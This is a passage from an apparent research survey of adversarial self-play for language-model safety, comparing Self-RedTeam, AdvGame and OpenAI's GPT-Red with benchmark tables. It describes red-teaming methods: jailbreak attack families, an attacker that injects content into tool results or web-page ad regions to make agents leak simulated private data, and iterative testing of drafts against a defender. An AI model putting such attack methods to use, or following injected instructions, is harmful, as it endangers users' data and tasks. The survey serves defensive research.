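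Liu and colleagues also prove that at an equilibrium of the idealized zero-sum game, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, which scores −1 for the defender, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The defender could then score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium. The argument assumes that a refusal scores zero and counts as safe, and "safe" means whatever the reward model rates as safe. Liu and colleagues note that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. The proof also assumes that each player can change strategy independently of the other, which two roles with the same weights cannot do.

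The experiments covered five models. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. WildJailbreak is a collection of disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless. "Quality" is the win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, as decided by a judge. Defender-only training uses the same reinforcement learning without an attacker. "Examples" means extra fine-tuning on ordinary answers.

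| Training | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests answered | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender-only | 51.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender-only, with examples | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with examples | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play protects better than training on fixed prompts, although adding the examples that restore quality reduces that protection by 10 points. The comparison doesn't show whether the attacker has to learn, because the fixed prompts appear to be the original, undisguised requests, which would mean that only self-play trained the defender on disguised ones. A frozen attacker that rewrote the same requests would have been a better control.

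Training the attacker against a defender that was also learning made its attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30 percent of the attacks from self-play. The defender also became more resistant to some attack methods that were not part of the training. On the 14-billion-parameter model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, still succeeded 66 percent of the time, down from 76 percent.

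Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's hidden layers. Latent adversarial training stopped nearly all harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of safe XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 percent. After Self-RedTeam, the share was about 95 percent.

### Two models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, rejected both the shared weights and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe, so the defender should be a separate model from the attacker. A zero-sum reward pays off for the attacker whenever the defender does badly, so the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. The attacker then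 learns to cause gibberish, so the defender learns little about jailbreaks.

AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as separate models and gives them different target responses, instead of making the attacker's objective the negative of the defender's. On a harmful request, the defender's goal is to deflect by offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker's goal is to make it comply. On a harmless request, these goals are swapped. A gibberish response meets neither model's goal. As in BETA training of image classifiers, the attacker's gain is no longer exactly the trainer's loss.

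At each step, the attacker rewrites a request in two ways, and the defender writes two replies to each rewrite. A judge picks the better reply to each rewrite by the defender's objective, then compares the two chosen replies by the attacker's objective to decide which rewrite was better. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the request always loses to one that keeps it. Because the judge compares only the defender's better replies, the attacker trains against a slightly stronger defender. Both models then update, but the next step's rewrites and replies come from running averages of their weights.

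Paulus and colleagues state that the game has a unique equilibrium, because a penalty for moving away from the original model gives each side a single best strategy. Their argument solves the defender's problem separately for every original request, as if the defender knew whether that request was harmful. But the defender sees only the rewritten prompt, and the attacker's task is to hide whether the original request was harmful. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the defender's best reply depends on how often each occurs, which in turn depends on the attacker. The uniqueness result therefore does not cover the game the two models actually play.

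On Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, these were the success rates of attacks computed against each finished model, in percent:

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

AdvGame resists attacks in ordinary prose far better than Self-RedTeam does, but it has no advantage against GCG's unreadable suffixes. Paulus and colleagues deliberately excluded such suffixes by using a penalty that keeps their attacker close to natural text. Self-RedTeam also looks weaker in this comparison than in its developers' tests, where PAIR's success rate on the same base model fell from 30.5 to 18.5 percent.

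The protection again came with more refusals of some harmless requests. The share of disguised but harmless WildJailbreak requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent, though the share of plainer XSTest questions it answered rose slightly, from 84.4 to 88.0 percent.

Paulus and colleagues ran the control that the Self-RedTeam experiments lacked, a version of AdvGame in which the attacker learned only to produce the right format and not to attack better. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of fixed attack prompts against the Qwen model. DAN is a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet.

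| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No running averages | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

A learning attacker helps, but the method keeps most of its benefit when the attacker doesn't learn. Removing the running averages hurts performance much more. This is consistent with the game with loss $\theta\delta$, where the average of the trainer's choices was better than any single choice, though averaging may also help by smoothing out noise. The judge's format also matters. Paulus and colleagues suspect that a model can more easily exploit a judge that assigns scores than one that compares two replies.

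### GPT-Red

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues cite that paper in explaining why OpenAI trained its own attacker, GPT-Red, which they described in July 2026. Training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and they call the run the largest safety training run on record.

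GPT-Red's main target is the agent, a model that acts through tools such as web search, email or a computer terminal. The attacker may change one tool result, or a few files without special privileges, and usually sees the user's latest message and the content it is about to alter. Browser agents such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are among the targets, and there the attacker may change only a set region of a web page, such as an advertisement. Training repeats these steps:

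1. Draw a task, its files and one defender from a population of models.
2. Choose a place for the attack and a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender. After a test it may see everything the defender did, often with the probabilities of the defender's tokens.
4. Discard the tests and check the final attack against the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
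5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task from that point.
6. Reward both sides and update both by reinforcement learning.

GPT-Red is only partly an amortized attacker, because the testing in step 3 is a search. In an experiment with a frozen attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack over a series of tests worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

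The attacker is usually rewarded for reaching its goal within the rules, and the defender for ignoring the injected instructions and finishing the user's task. A defender that abandons the task at the first suspicious sentence denies the attacker its reward but gets none itself. This removes the trivial solution of refusing everything, which R2D2 needed a separate loss to prevent. The defender can be rewarded this way because a program or a judge can usually check the result of the agent's original task.

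In jailbreaks, which have no such background task, the attacker tries to raise a score for how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful one, and the defender tries to lower it. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation or a similar change, because the reply would give the attacker nothing new. They also reject conversations that a user would not plausibly have.

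The population of defenders guards against the mode collapse seen in the early single-defender runs. Updating the defenders also helps, because an attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and was more likely to collapse.

Wallace and colleagues checked whether self-play was cycling by matching attackers and defenders from different stages of one run. In the game with loss $\theta\delta$, a late attacker would do no better than an early one against early defenders. In their run, later attackers were almost always better against every defender. The defender's resistance to attacks outside the training set also rose fairly steadily. Both results count against a simple cycle, though neither proves that the run was approaching an equilibrium.

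In a smaller experiment, they trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt, a frozen model that could also test drafts on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The third produced the fastest gains and the most robust defender. Because the second could already adapt to the current defender within each attempt, the third's advantage over it is evidence that updating the attacker's weights helps. The experiment used a smaller defender and only direct injections, in which a message tries to override higher-ranked instructions. AdvGame's control also suggests that updating the attacker helps, though the benefit was modest.

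The final GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier models and GPT-5.5 itself. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition. Against GPT-5.1, it found more working attacks than the human competitors had, although they add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not think of. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office.

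They contrast this breadth with earlier programmes that either prompted an attacker without training it or trained one on narrow goals in few environments. One example they give is *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which concerns Google's model.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

Starting with GPT-5.2, OpenAI trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. For GPT-5.6, it mixed attacks from the finished GPT-Red into the model's ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-Red supplied prompts for this training, and Wallace and colleagues do not describe GPT-5.6 as one of the defenders that trained alongside it.

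Wallace and colleagues held back several kinds of test from training. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the entire coding-agent domain. GPT-5.6's robustness on these tests ranged from just over 50 percent to 89 percent. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, since they say that noise or ambiguity can keep any model from a perfect score.

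In a repeat of the competition exercise, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for each model and could test its drafts. Its average success rate fell with each model generation and was below 4 percent for GPT-5.6. After a person corrected one grading error, the results also showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every human-written attack in the competition's dataset. Robustness to direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6.

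OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and in several of them GPT-Red was also the attacker. A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks may have learned to recognize their style. The exercise partly answers this objection because GPT-Red could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6, but it had been trained against older models. Training it further against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, and so would using an attacker that another group had built independently. The human-written attacks do come from outside, but they can't adapt to GPT-5.6.

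Even if fewer than 4 percent of attempts work, an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed. The real risk could be lower, though, because the exercise left out the other safeguards around OpenAI's products. The figures also mainly concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks that unfold over several messages.
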